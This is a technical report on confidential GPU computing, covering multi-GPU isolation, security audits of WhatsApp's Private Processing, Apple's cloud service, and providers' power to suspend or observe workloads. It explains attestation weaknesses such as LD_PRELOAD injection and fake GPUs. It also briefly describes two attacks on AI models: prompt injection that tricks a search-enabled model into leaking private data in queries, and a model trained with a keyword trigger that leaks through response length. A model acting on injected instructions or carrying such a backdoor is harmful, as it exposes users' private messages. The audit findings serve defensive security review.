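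NVIDIA's rules for confidential containers do not allow a provider to divide the eight GPUs in a B300 server among several tenants. Otherwise, a provider can do so. The GPUs communicate through two NVSwitch chips, and a program called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can reach each other. The provider chooses from 15 predefined groups: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight single GPUs. A tenant who needs three GPUs therefore has to rent four.

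Yin and Wang started two tenants side by side with two GPUs each, and each tenant could see only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the rate between the CVM and a GPU through one context. Groups of four GPUs started and passed attestation, but software problems prevented a test with real computation. A bug in Fabric Manager blocked the test with eight, though the B200 results show that confidential groups of eight work.

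Fabric Manager runs on the host, under the infrastructure owner's control. A tenant can verify its CVM and each GPU, and can check from inside the CVM that the links appear healthy, but it cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the GPU group, how the provider configured it, or what routes it programmed into the switches. A dishonest owner could send traffic between two GPUs along a different path without the change appearing in the attestation evidence.

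On Blackwell, NVLink encryption should keep misrouted traffic unreadable, so misrouting would mainly let the owner interrupt the work or observe how much data moves. This conclusion rests on the design, because Yin and Wang did not try to attack the switches. NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper mode, by contrast, includes the four switches in its attestation but leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

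Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that tenants can attest, and signing the routes it sets. Until NVIDIA or the cloud providers do something like this, a tenant can avoid the gap by using a single GPU. Renting the whole server keeps other customers off the switches, but the server's owner still controls them.

### From one rack to thousands of GPUs

Vera Rubin NVL72 would raise the limit from eight GPUs to 72. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has offered the hardware since about October 1, 2026 (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*), but as with Oracle's systems, customers may not be able to switch on confidential mode. NVIDIA's hardware list for confidential containers includes Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but no rack system. The Blackwell benchmarks do not measure how much encryption slows 72 GPUs working together.

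Companies train the largest models on thousands of GPUs spread across many racks. NVIDIA connects its Rubin racks through InfiniBand or Ethernet, which NVLink encryption does not cover. Normally a network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on Blackwell. The data must instead go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to another CPU and then to the other GPU, passing through a bounce buffer at both ends. The infrastructure owner also controls the network, so the CVM has to encrypt the data again before sending it.

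They did not measure the resulting speed, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose many eight-GPU servers train copies of the 41-billion-weight model on different data and combine their updates after each step. At two bytes per weight, the updates come to 82 gigabytes, or about 10 for each GPU. With the usual method of combining them, each GPU sends about twice its share:

2 × 82 GB ÷ 8 = 20.5 GB

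A network connection of 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, which is common in such servers, would carry this data in 0.4 seconds. The encrypted path to the CPU runs at about 10 gigabytes per second and would take two seconds. If the servers could not compute during the transfer, each 15.8-second step would take about 10% longer, in addition to the 13% slowdown that protection already causes inside the server.

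The real slowdown would probably be larger, because the calculation assumes that all eight GPUs can use their encrypted paths at full speed at once and that re-encrypting the data for the network takes no time. A frontier model is also too large for one server, so the GPUs would have to send intermediate results over the network during each step as well as updates at the end.

Security also becomes harder to manage. Ten thousand GPUs, at eight per server, would require 1,250 servers, and the model owner would have to attest every one before releasing any keys. If each server held a full copy of the model, as in the calculation, an attacker who broke into any one of them could steal it.

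For now, a tenant cannot run frontier training across thousands of GPUs inside one protected environment. It could link many separately attested servers and accept slow traffic between them, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this at scale. Direct device access through TDISP could remove the detour through the CPU if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Asad and Grunseid write that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

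Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA recommends for AI labs, may be a quicker route for large developers. Sina gives its launch date as October 21, 2026. The Blackwell benchmarks came before that, so they do not show whether Confidential Bare Metal allows fast traffic between servers.

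## What audits of deployed services found

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. This normally rules out features such as AI summaries of unread messages, because a language model on a server needs the plaintext. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built Private Processing to offer such features by running the models in AMD confidential virtual machines (CVMs), some with NVIDIA H100s attached. Meta owns the servers, operates the service and supplies the models, so the system has to protect users from Meta itself.

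Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to review the system before launch. Their August 2025 reports cover the complete service from the phone to the GPU, whereas most research on confidential computing examines attacks on a single chip.

### From the phone to the model

A request for a summary passes through equipment run by two companies, and the phone relies on a third to vouch for the software. The phone first gets an anonymous token from Meta, which shows that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It then sends the encrypted request through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, which removes the phone's IP address. Because Meta doesn't know who sent the request, a dishonest employee can't pick out one person's messages and route them to a tampered machine.

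Inside this outer encryption, the phone opens an attested TLS connection to a CVM called the Orchestrator. The phone checks the attestation report from AMD's processor and looks for a signature by Cloudflare, which keeps a log of the software versions that Meta has approved. Meta could still approve a version that copied everyone's messages, and attestation would succeed, but the log gives outsiders a chance to discover it.

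The Orchestrator sends the messages to a CVM with a GPU, where a model writes the summary. A second model, in another CVM, checks that the summary meets Meta's standards. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, identify the summarizer as Llama 3 8B, an open model the same size as the 16-gigabyte example. Each model ran on a single GPU.

### Inputs that nobody measured

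Six Trail of Bits consultants reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing system in February 2025, with full access to its source code and machines. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high-severity.

| High-severity issue | What an attacker could do | State after the fix review |
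|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured environment variables | Run code inside the CVM | Fixed |
| Unmeasured hardware tables | Read and write the CVM's memory | Fixed |
| No freshness guarantee in attestation reports | Reuse an old report with a stolen key | Fixed |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | Substitute a fake GPU that records data | Fixed |
| Firmware version taken from the report itself | Pass off outdated firmware as current | Fixed |
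| Any genuine AMD chip accepted | Forge reports with a key from a chip elsewhere | Partly fixed |
| Entries from any log accepted | Pass off software from an unmonitored test log as approved | Fixed |
| Software images that outsiders cannot rebuild | Hide a change in approved software | Partly fixed |

The first issue arose because each CVM loaded some settings from a disk image that the host supplied and the launch measurement didn't cover. One file in the image set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load an extra library of code. An engineer who could log in to the host could use it to run a malicious library inside the CVM with full administrator rights. The measurement would stay the same, so phones would continue to send messages. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, whose values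 can have at most 50 characters and can't contain the slashes used in file paths.

The hypervisor also supplies ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can include small programs that the operating system runs at startup. Hess and colleagues created a table for a nonexistent device. The table's program wrote a chosen value to a chosen memory address, and they then found the value at that address inside the CVM. An attacker could use the same method to extract messages or keys. Meta switched to a bootloader that checks the tables against an expected hash, and AMD's launch measurement now covers that hash.

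### Evidence that nobody checked

Before the review, the attestation report contained no timestamp or random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into a CVM once could save its report and TLS key, then impersonate it indefinitely from any machine. Meta now includes a random number from the phone's opening TLS message in every report, as the auditors recommended. This stops replays but not the relay attack on attested TLS that Sardar and colleagues later described. In a later blog post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the TLS handshake instead.

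Meta's software switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested or verified the GPU's attestation report. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could install a PCIe device that imitated a GPU in confidential mode, recorded the data and passed the work to a real GPU in normal mode. The CPU's attestation would still be genuine. Meta responded by having the CVM check the GPUs and the switches between them before starting the service.

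Two other issues involved compromised AMD processors. In the first, phones relied on the firmware version in the attestation report, where compromised firmware can write any number. They now compare it with the version in AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't alter. This check doesn't help if an attacker has the chip's root seed, as in the attack on Milan. The second issue was leaked signing keys. Hess and colleagues note that keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online and that AMD still issues certificates for them, valid for seven years. At the time, a phone would have accepted a report signed with any of these keys.

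Meta now registers its processors when it first enrolls them and publishes hashes of their certificates in Cloudflare's log. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix, because a processor could already be compromised when Meta registers it. They recommend using only Genoa or later chips, sealing the servers in tamper-evident enclosures and having outside reviewers inspect new hardware.

The eight high-severity issues lay in what Meta's software measured, how Meta configured it and what the phones and CVMs checked. None required a new flaw in a chip. Some were much easier to exploit than the laboratory attacks. The first needed little more than an edited file and access to the host. Meta could fix most of them by changing its own code, whereas nobody can repair the boot code in a Milan processor. A company that rents the newest confidential GPUs could still make the same mistakes, and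 Trail of Bits expects that other deployments will.

By the end of the fix review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity. In one of them, Hess and colleagues warned that the tokenizer's memory accesses could reveal users' text, though they did not test this. They suggested converting text to tokens on the phone instead. Meta replied that it would follow the research. The issue now looks more serious because *TDXRay* later demonstrated this kind of attack on Intel processors.

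### What the second review added

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one open because of planned development. Bakos Lang and colleagues highlight three, which they rated medium and Meta fixed:

- The hypervisor could attach network cards to the CVM, and the CVM would activate them, which opened a route for copying data out.
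- Phones accepted Cloudflare's signature on a software image no matter how old it was, so an attacker could keep using a version with known flaws.
- Meta itself distributed the keys with which phones encrypted requests to its gateway. It could have given one user a unique key and recognised that person's requests despite the relay. Fastly now distributes the keys.

The network card problem is not among the 28 issues in the other audit. Either the first team missed it or the code had changed, and either is a reason not to rely on a single review. The firms also disagreed about severity. Hess and colleagues listed the missing expiry date on software images as only informational. NCC Group's score combines severity with the difficulty of an attack, while Trail of Bits rates difficulty separately, so comparing their counts of high-severity findings would be misleading.

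Bakos Lang and colleagues also examined the role of Fastly and Cloudflare. The protection against targeting individual users assumes that neither company colludes with Meta. But both have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the threat to their reputations is ultimately what restrains them. This is a weaker safeguard than encryption, but Meta still could not carry out such an attack alone.

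The review was less convincing on physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered them improbable if the system accepts only Meta's own devices, because they require custom tools, expert knowledge and time. TEE.fail, published two months later, showed that such attacks can be cheap.

### What had changed by October 2026

Meta has updated its technical description of the system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), twice since launch. The latest version, from October 20, 2026, shows several improvements over the system the audits examined. In 2025, a CVM created its TLS key at startup and might use it for a long time. It now creates a new key and a new attestation report for each connection, so an attacker would have to steal the key during the handshake.

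The CVM also no longer relies on the host for the time, because a dishonest host could set the clock back to make expired software look current. At startup, the CVM gets an authenticated timestamp over the network, then counts forward with a processor clock that the hypervisor can't influence. Meta publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours.

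The GPU check has become stricter too. Meta hard-codes into the CVM's software the permitted versions of the GPU's startup firmware and of the NVLink switches, and the CVM shuts down if any check fails. Meta told the auditors that it planned to add revocation checks, but it does not explain in its description of the GPU check how the CVM would learn that NVIDIA had revoked a certificate.

Some features now use several GPUs, which increases the exposure because the H100 does not encrypt NVLink traffic between them. Meta argues that the link is very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap it. Meta is also considering Blackwell as an alternative.

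A new web search feature sends some text out of the protected environment by design. When a user asks about recent events, the model can write a search query, which goes in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, and users can see the queries or turn the feature off. Each prompt can lead to up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, so as many as 500 characters can leave per prompt.

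Web search also makes prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, someone hides instructions to the model in text that it will process. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider prompt injection a serious risk, partly because the model had no access to sensitive functions. But a model that can search the web could be tricked into putting private details in a query. Meta still states in its threat model that its features share no data with anyone else and that prompt injection therefore exposes nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the search feature. The limit on the number of queries is partly a defence against this attack, but 500 characters are enough for a password or a medical diagnosis.

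### What an audit cannot establish

An audit describes the software at one moment. Meta releases a new base image for its CVMs about once a week, so the code that the auditors read in early 2025 is long out of use. Both firms also worked within a fixed time, and neither examined such important components as AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware or the internal operations of Fastly and Cloudflare. Trail of Bits attempted no physical attacks.

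Outsiders also cannot fully confirm that the approved image matches the source code reviewers have seen. Hess and colleagues give the example of a developer who alters the bootloader so that it compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a computer could quickly find a malicious file that passes. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests and enter the log as an approved version. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each component comes from, which makes such a change harder to hide. As of the fix review, independent researchers still could not rebuild the complete image and compare the hashes.

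The log has a weakness of its own, because nothing ties its entries together. Cloudflare could show one history to a researcher and another to someone who looks later. Hess and colleagues suggest calculating each new log value *d* from the previous one and the new entry *t*:

*d*ₓ₊₁ = *H*(*d*ₓ, *t*ₓ₊₁)

Here *H* is a hash function, so two people with the same latest value would know they had the same history. As of October 2026, Meta still describes the log as a simple one maintained by a third party.

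Another gap is that Meta publishes its models' hashes but keeps the weights private, so the public can't test how the models behave. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give unusually long answers when a message contains certain keywords. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could then spot those conversations by their size. Meta agreed that this was possible but considered the impact low. Users of a service that keeps its weights secret have to trust either the company or reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements.

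### Attesting a CPU and a GPU together

Meta controls its own servers, but most tenants depend on what their cloud provider offers. In April 2025, CENSUS tested what Google Cloud offered on early-access machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's attestation service was supposed to check the CPU and GPU together, but compatibility problems prevented this on Google's machines.

CENSUS therefore linked the CPU and GPU checks by hand. The CVM created a certificate and put its hash in the CPU quote, together with a random number from the client. After verifying the quote, the client connected to the CVM, confirmed that it presented the same certificate and asked it to attest the GPU. However, the CVM chose the random number for the GPU check, so the client had to trust the CVM's software to request fresh evidence. The GPU's report also does not cover the driver, so a tenant has to verify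 the driver through the CPU's measurements, for example by including the whole system disk in them.

CENSUS rebuilt the Intel enclave that signs TDX quotes and obtained the expected hash. It could not do the same for the TDX module, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it, or for Google's virtual machine firmware, because the source code was not public. It also found a bug in Intel's attestation service and saw this as a reason to compare the service's responses with the original quote. Installing a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the CVM's operating system, so a tenant could not simply install the latest version to get a security fix.

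It is unclear whether Intel's combined check now works for ordinary customers on Google Cloud. Google has since added Blackwell GPUs and worked with Apple to build a large service that uses them with Intel's TDX. This suggests joint attestation is now practical there, at least for a partner with Apple's resources.

### Who is protected from whom

Confidential GPUs can protect different parties, and the evidence of actual use varies.

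| Party protected | Protected from | System | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp user | Meta, which runs the service | Private Processing | In operation, with two published audits |
| Apple user | Apple and Google | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Announced by Apple, Google and NVIDIA |
| Model owner | Customer that hosts the model | NVIDIA's reference architecture | Published design |
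| Model owner | Cloud provider | Design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Published design |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that it previously ran only in Apple's own data centers. The new version combines Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the requirements have not changed: the servers keep no user data after a request, administrators have no special access to running servers, and outside researchers can verify the privacy commitments.

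Apple's service is the clearest example of a large company using confidential GPUs on another company's servers. Google Cloud (2026) confirms that Apple and Google built the serving platform together, and NVIDIA states that its GPUs "are now used" for the service. Apple's users, unlike Meta's, get some protection because different companies operate the service and own the infrastructure. The separation is incomplete, because Google also supplies the Titan chip and helped build the models.

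Both services mainly protect what users type. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a system can protect these inputs without protecting the model's weights, or the reverse. Their examples include a developer that installs its model on a customer's premises or at a small local data center without revealing the weights. NVIDIA's reference architecture also serves this purpose, and in it the model owner holds the key while another company runs the servers. Physical security is harder when the customer hosts the model, because the customer can open the server and may have no outside guards or auditors.

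Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design that would depend less on the CPU. A key service could release the decryption key directly to the GPU after checking the GPU's own attestation. The CPU would then only forward encrypted data, and the host software would not need a TEE. NVIDIA's confidential mode still depends on the CVM.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber organisations to the most capable states. At these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, but the TEE must protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their guarantees, so their current processors do not meet this condition by themselves.

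The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles and does not establish that Anthropic serves its Claude models this way. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer uses confidential GPUs in production to hide its weights from a cloud provider. The confirmed deployments protect users' messages and requests, and Meta's deployment runs entirely on Meta's own servers.

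## What the owner can still do from outside

A cloud provider can switch off a confidential GPU workload as easily as an ordinary one. The host schedules processor time for a confidential virtual machine (CVM), carries its network traffic and controls its power supply. The provider also keeps its usual business records, such as who rents how many GPUs and for how long.

### Why denial of service is excluded

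NVIDIA's design protects a tenant's service from other customers. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware limits which memory a GPU can reach, so a malicious tenant can't use its GPU to disrupt a neighbour's virtual machine. The only interference they exclude from this protection is interference by the host. Gu and colleagues note the same exclusion for CPU protections, so a tenant can't avoid the problem by switching between Intel and AMD.

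Cryptography can't stop the owner from turning the machine off. Encryption and authentication tags protect only data, and even homomorphic encryption needs the owner to run the computation. If the owner shuts the machine down, the tenant can notice that the answers have stopped, and can move elsewhere or go to court.

The owner can also slow a workload without stopping it. A hypervisor can pause a CVM and resume it later, give it less processor time or drop some of its network traffic. Deliberate slowing is harder to prove than an outage, because congestion and faulty equipment have the same effect.

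Strict security checks give the owner more ways to interfere. If a CVM needs fresh certificate information from NVIDIA before it can receive its key, the owner can keep it from working by blocking that one request.

### What a stop destroys

Stopping the machine doesn't give the owner the model's weights, because the hardware destroys its temporary keys. If the 16-gigabyte model was answering requests, the tenant loses the unfinished answers and the stored context of current conversations. The tenant can reload the weights in seconds or minutes once it has another machine.

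A training job has more to lose, because its weights change at every step. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the other values needed to resume training. Suppose a job runs on 8,192 GPUs and saves an encrypted checkpoint every 30 minutes. The worst time for a stop is just before the next checkpoint:

8,192 GPUs × 0.5 hours = 4,096 GPU-hours

A stop at a random moment would lose half as much work on average. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, even the worst case comes to about $12,300. Restarting can easily cost more, because the tenant has to start 1,024 eight-GPU servers, attest each one, release the keys and load the checkpoint. If that takes an hour, another 8,192 GPU-hours are lost. Saving every ten minutes would cut the maximum loss of work to about 1,365 GPU-hours but would not shorten the restart.

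A hostile owner could do much more damage than a single random outage. Checkpoints usually leave the servers as large bursts of traffic, so the owner can work out when the next one is due and stop the job just before it. If it did this every time, training would never advance. Stopping one server would be enough, because the GPUs combine their results at every step and the other 1,023 servers would have to wait until the tenant replaced the missing one or reorganised the job.

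If the checkpoints are on the owner's disks, the owner can also delete them, refuse to return them, or supply last week's checkpoint in place of today's. The old file would decrypt correctly and have a valid tag, because the tenant created it. The tenant can detect the switch by recording the number and hash of the latest checkpoint somewhere the owner can't change.

### Recovering with another provider

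A tenant can limit the harm by storing copies of its checkpoints and software image with a second provider and keeping the keys away from both providers. The second provider then holds only encrypted files until the tenant needs that provider's machines, so the extra copy adds little risk of theft.

The plan fails if something essential still depends on the first provider. Railway, which hosts other companies' applications, discovered such a dependency on May 19, 2026, when Google Cloud suspended its production account. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says an automated action had incorrectly flagged the account. Railway regained access within about ten minutes, but all its virtual machines were still stopped and its disks unavailable. The last disks came back about an hour and a half later, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

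Railway also ran applications on Amazon's cloud and on its own servers, and these kept working at first. But the equipment that directed users to them got its routing information from a service hosted at Google. When the stored copies of that information expired, users could no longer reach any of Railway's applications, although many were still running. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for this part of the design. According to InfoQ (2026), Google had given no public reason for the suspension, so their explanation of it is one-sided.

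The incident report doesn't mention confidential computing, but a confidential workload has more dependencies of this kind. If the tenant's key service runs in the suspended account, the tenant can't decrypt the copies it keeps elsewhere. The tenant also has to add the second provider's processors to its list of approved chips and test the whole key-release process there before an emergency.

Hardware is the hardest thing to replace. A tenant can probably find one GPU the same day, but it might wait weeks or months for 8,192 GPUs with a fast network, confidential mode and a compatible CPU and driver, unless it has paid to reserve them in advance.

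### Who else can stop a confidential workload

Attestation gives several parties besides the infrastructure owner some power to stop a workload, though most of them can only prevent it from starting again.

| Party | How it can interfere | Effect on a running workload | Effect on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure owner | Cuts power, network access or processor time | Stops it or makes it unreachable | Prevents it |
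| Landlord, power company or network company | Cuts the service it supplies to the data center | Stops it or makes it unreachable | Prevents it until the service returns |
| Operator of the key service | Withholds the decryption key | None if the CVM already has the key | The CVM can't decrypt the weights |
| Operator of the verifier | Rejects the evidence or goes offline | None until the next check | The key service withholds the key |
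| Chip maker | Revokes a certificate or withdraws approval of firmware | None until the next check | Attestation fails once the verifier has the update |

A key service can refuse to send a key, but it can't take back one that the CVM already holds. Revoking a certificate likewise takes effect only at the next check, so a job that attests once at startup could continue for weeks after NVIDIA revokes its GPUs' certificates. A model owner who wants a faster response can require repeated attestation and program the CVM to stop if a check fails. Whoever runs the verifier can then also stop a running workload.

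NVIDIA's decisions matter most because they apply at every provider. A tenant that switches cloud providers will still get GPUs with NVIDIA certificates. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate for a whole GPU model, attestation would fail for every GPU of that model. NVIDIA could also withdraw the reference values for an old firmware version, and tenants could not replace that firmware with their own, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

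The design would let NVIDIA exclude a customer through revocation, though it does not appear to have done so. A model owner that runs its own verifier with stored reference values could ignore such a revocation and keep working, but it would also miss genuine warnings.

### Suspensions on record

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported in August that the Israeli military used Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, which Microsoft's terms of service prohibit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

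Smith states that Microsoft never accessed the ministry's content. The company examined its own records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report and included evidence that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith adds that the newspaper had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the outside law firm and its technical consultants did not access the content either.

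Neither document mentions confidential computing. Microsoft says it didn't look at the content as a matter of policy, and nothing in its account suggests that hardware would have stopped it. But it found enough evidence to act using only usage records, internal documents and outside reporting, which a provider that could not read the content would also have had.

The suspension had limited effect, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official said it would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the military from moving the work to its other Azure subscriptions. In its summary, Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud. A suspension may do little more than delay a customer that can still retrieve its data and has another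 supplier.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was restricting access to the refiner's own data even though its licences were fully paid. According to Hydrocarbon Processing (2025), Nayara told the Delhi High Court that its employees could not reach their official email or the data they needed for daily work. The court issued a notice on July 28, and WorldECR (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing.

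Nayara complained that it could not access its own data. A recent copy stored with another company would have helped, but confidential computing would not have, because encryption does not guarantee access.

### What the owner knows without looking inside

The provider knows its customer's name, payment details and contract. It assigns the machines, so it knows the type and number of GPUs and how long the customer uses them. It can measure the electricity each server or rack draws, the size of the files on its disks, and the volume and destination of network traffic.

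These records are enough to estimate the scale of a training run. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the common 16-bit formats. If a tenant rents 8,192 of them for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the upper limit is

8,192 × 2.6 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Training often runs at less than half the maximum speed, so the true figure would probably be under 10²⁵. The provider can make this estimate from an invoice and the chip's published speed.

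The provider can also guess the type of workload from the pattern of use. High, steady power use for weeks, with regular bursts of data to storage, suggests training. Power use and traffic that rise and fall with the working day suggest a service with human users. A tenant could disguise the pattern by running useless computations and sending dummy data, but it would have to pay for both. The provider can't tell from its ordinary records whether a model was trained on medical papers or malicious code. To infer the content, it would need the side channels that researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory.

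### The dispute over lost visibility

Supporters of confidential computing see this loss of visibility as the benefit, since nobody at the provider can search prompts or copy weights, even under government pressure. The objection is that a provider that can't see a workload may not notice when a customer uses it to cause harm.

Some governments and companies want cloud providers to watch their customers more closely. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that on December 8 Smith was to renew a call for a US law that would require cloud companies to screen customers that develop AI on their infrastructure and report questionable behaviour. Confidential mode doesn't interfere with screening, which concerns the customer's identity, but it makes reporting harder if the questionable behaviour takes place inside the CVM.

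US export controls depend on both kinds of information. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence for chips going to overseas data centers that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to certain companies. These companies have headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries, including China, under a US arms embargo. Data centers have to investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

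A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security already included similar checks. It required applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users that are located, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Russia or six other places. A data center can collect this information, and measure the volume of computing, without reading any customer's data.

The November rule has one exception that depends on the workload's purpose, for commercial recommender systems such as those online shops use to suggest products. If the customer runs in confidential mode, the data center can't look inside to confirm that its GPUs are training a recommender and not a large language model. It has to rely on the customer's word, the pattern of use or some form of attestation.

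Attestation could help with this, because a tenant can prove to the provider or a regulator which program it runs, just as it does to its own key service. This would work well for a program that can only serve one approved model and record its use, but less well for training, because the same general-purpose program can train many kinds of model. The evidence would also have to cover the program's settings and data.

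Monitoring can also take place inside the protected environment. A company that sells answers from its own model controls the program that receives the prompts, so it can look for misuse even if the cloud provider can't. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Such records contain what users typed, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the original prompts.

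Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to monitor. If a tenant runs one on confidential GPUs, neither the model's developer nor the infrastructure owner can see the prompts. The News International reports that Smith sees customer checks as an extra layer of protection for these models in particular. Such checks would catch a customer with a false identity or forbidden owners, but not a legitimate company whose employee misuses the machines.

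Confidential computing reduces cloud providers' oversight less than it might seem, because large providers such as Microsoft and AWS already restrict their own access to customers' content. It mainly removes the option to make an exception and look at that content in a serious case. A provider that strongly suspects misuse must then either continue the service or cut it off on indirect evidence, which could lead to more wrongful suspensions.

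This trade-off seems reasonable for workloads with valuable weights or private prompts. A provider that can read content to detect misuse also leaves that content open to intruders and dishonest staff. Identity checks and usage records still work in confidential mode. The argument would be easier to settle if providers published how often they discover serious misuse by reading content and how often they discover it in other ways.

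### Orders to disclose and orders to suspend

A government can order a provider to hand over a tenant's data. If the tenant keeps its keys elsewhere and the hardware protection holds, the provider can supply only encrypted files and its own records about the tenant. The government then has to approach the tenant or the operator of the key service, perhaps in another country, or try to make the provider tamper with its own servers. If the tenant has left its key in the provider's key service, the provider may be able to decrypt the files and comply in full.

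An order to suspend service faces no such obstacle. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. By the next day, Anthropic had disabled both models for all its customers, which it said was necessary to ensure compliance.

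Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. It still complied with the order while trying to get access restored. Anthropic is a model developer and switched off its own service, but a cloud provider could obey a similar order just as quickly, whether or not its customers used confidential mode.

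Confidential mode could even make a suspension broader. If the provider can't distinguish the users inside a CVM, it can't block only some of them, so it has to stop the whole machine unless the tenant cooperates.

The law is sometimes less clear than in Anthropic's case. WorldECR writes that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut off Nayara, although EU law may still have bound Microsoft's European operations. A tenant in one country can therefore lose its service because of a decision in another, even if its own government objects.

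Keeping the keys outside the provider's control, and preferably outside its government's reach, protects the owner against a disclosure order. To guard against a suspension order, the owner needs a second provider under a different government's jurisdiction. Both providers would probably still use NVIDIA's GPUs, so a US order restricting NVIDIA's attestation services could affect both.
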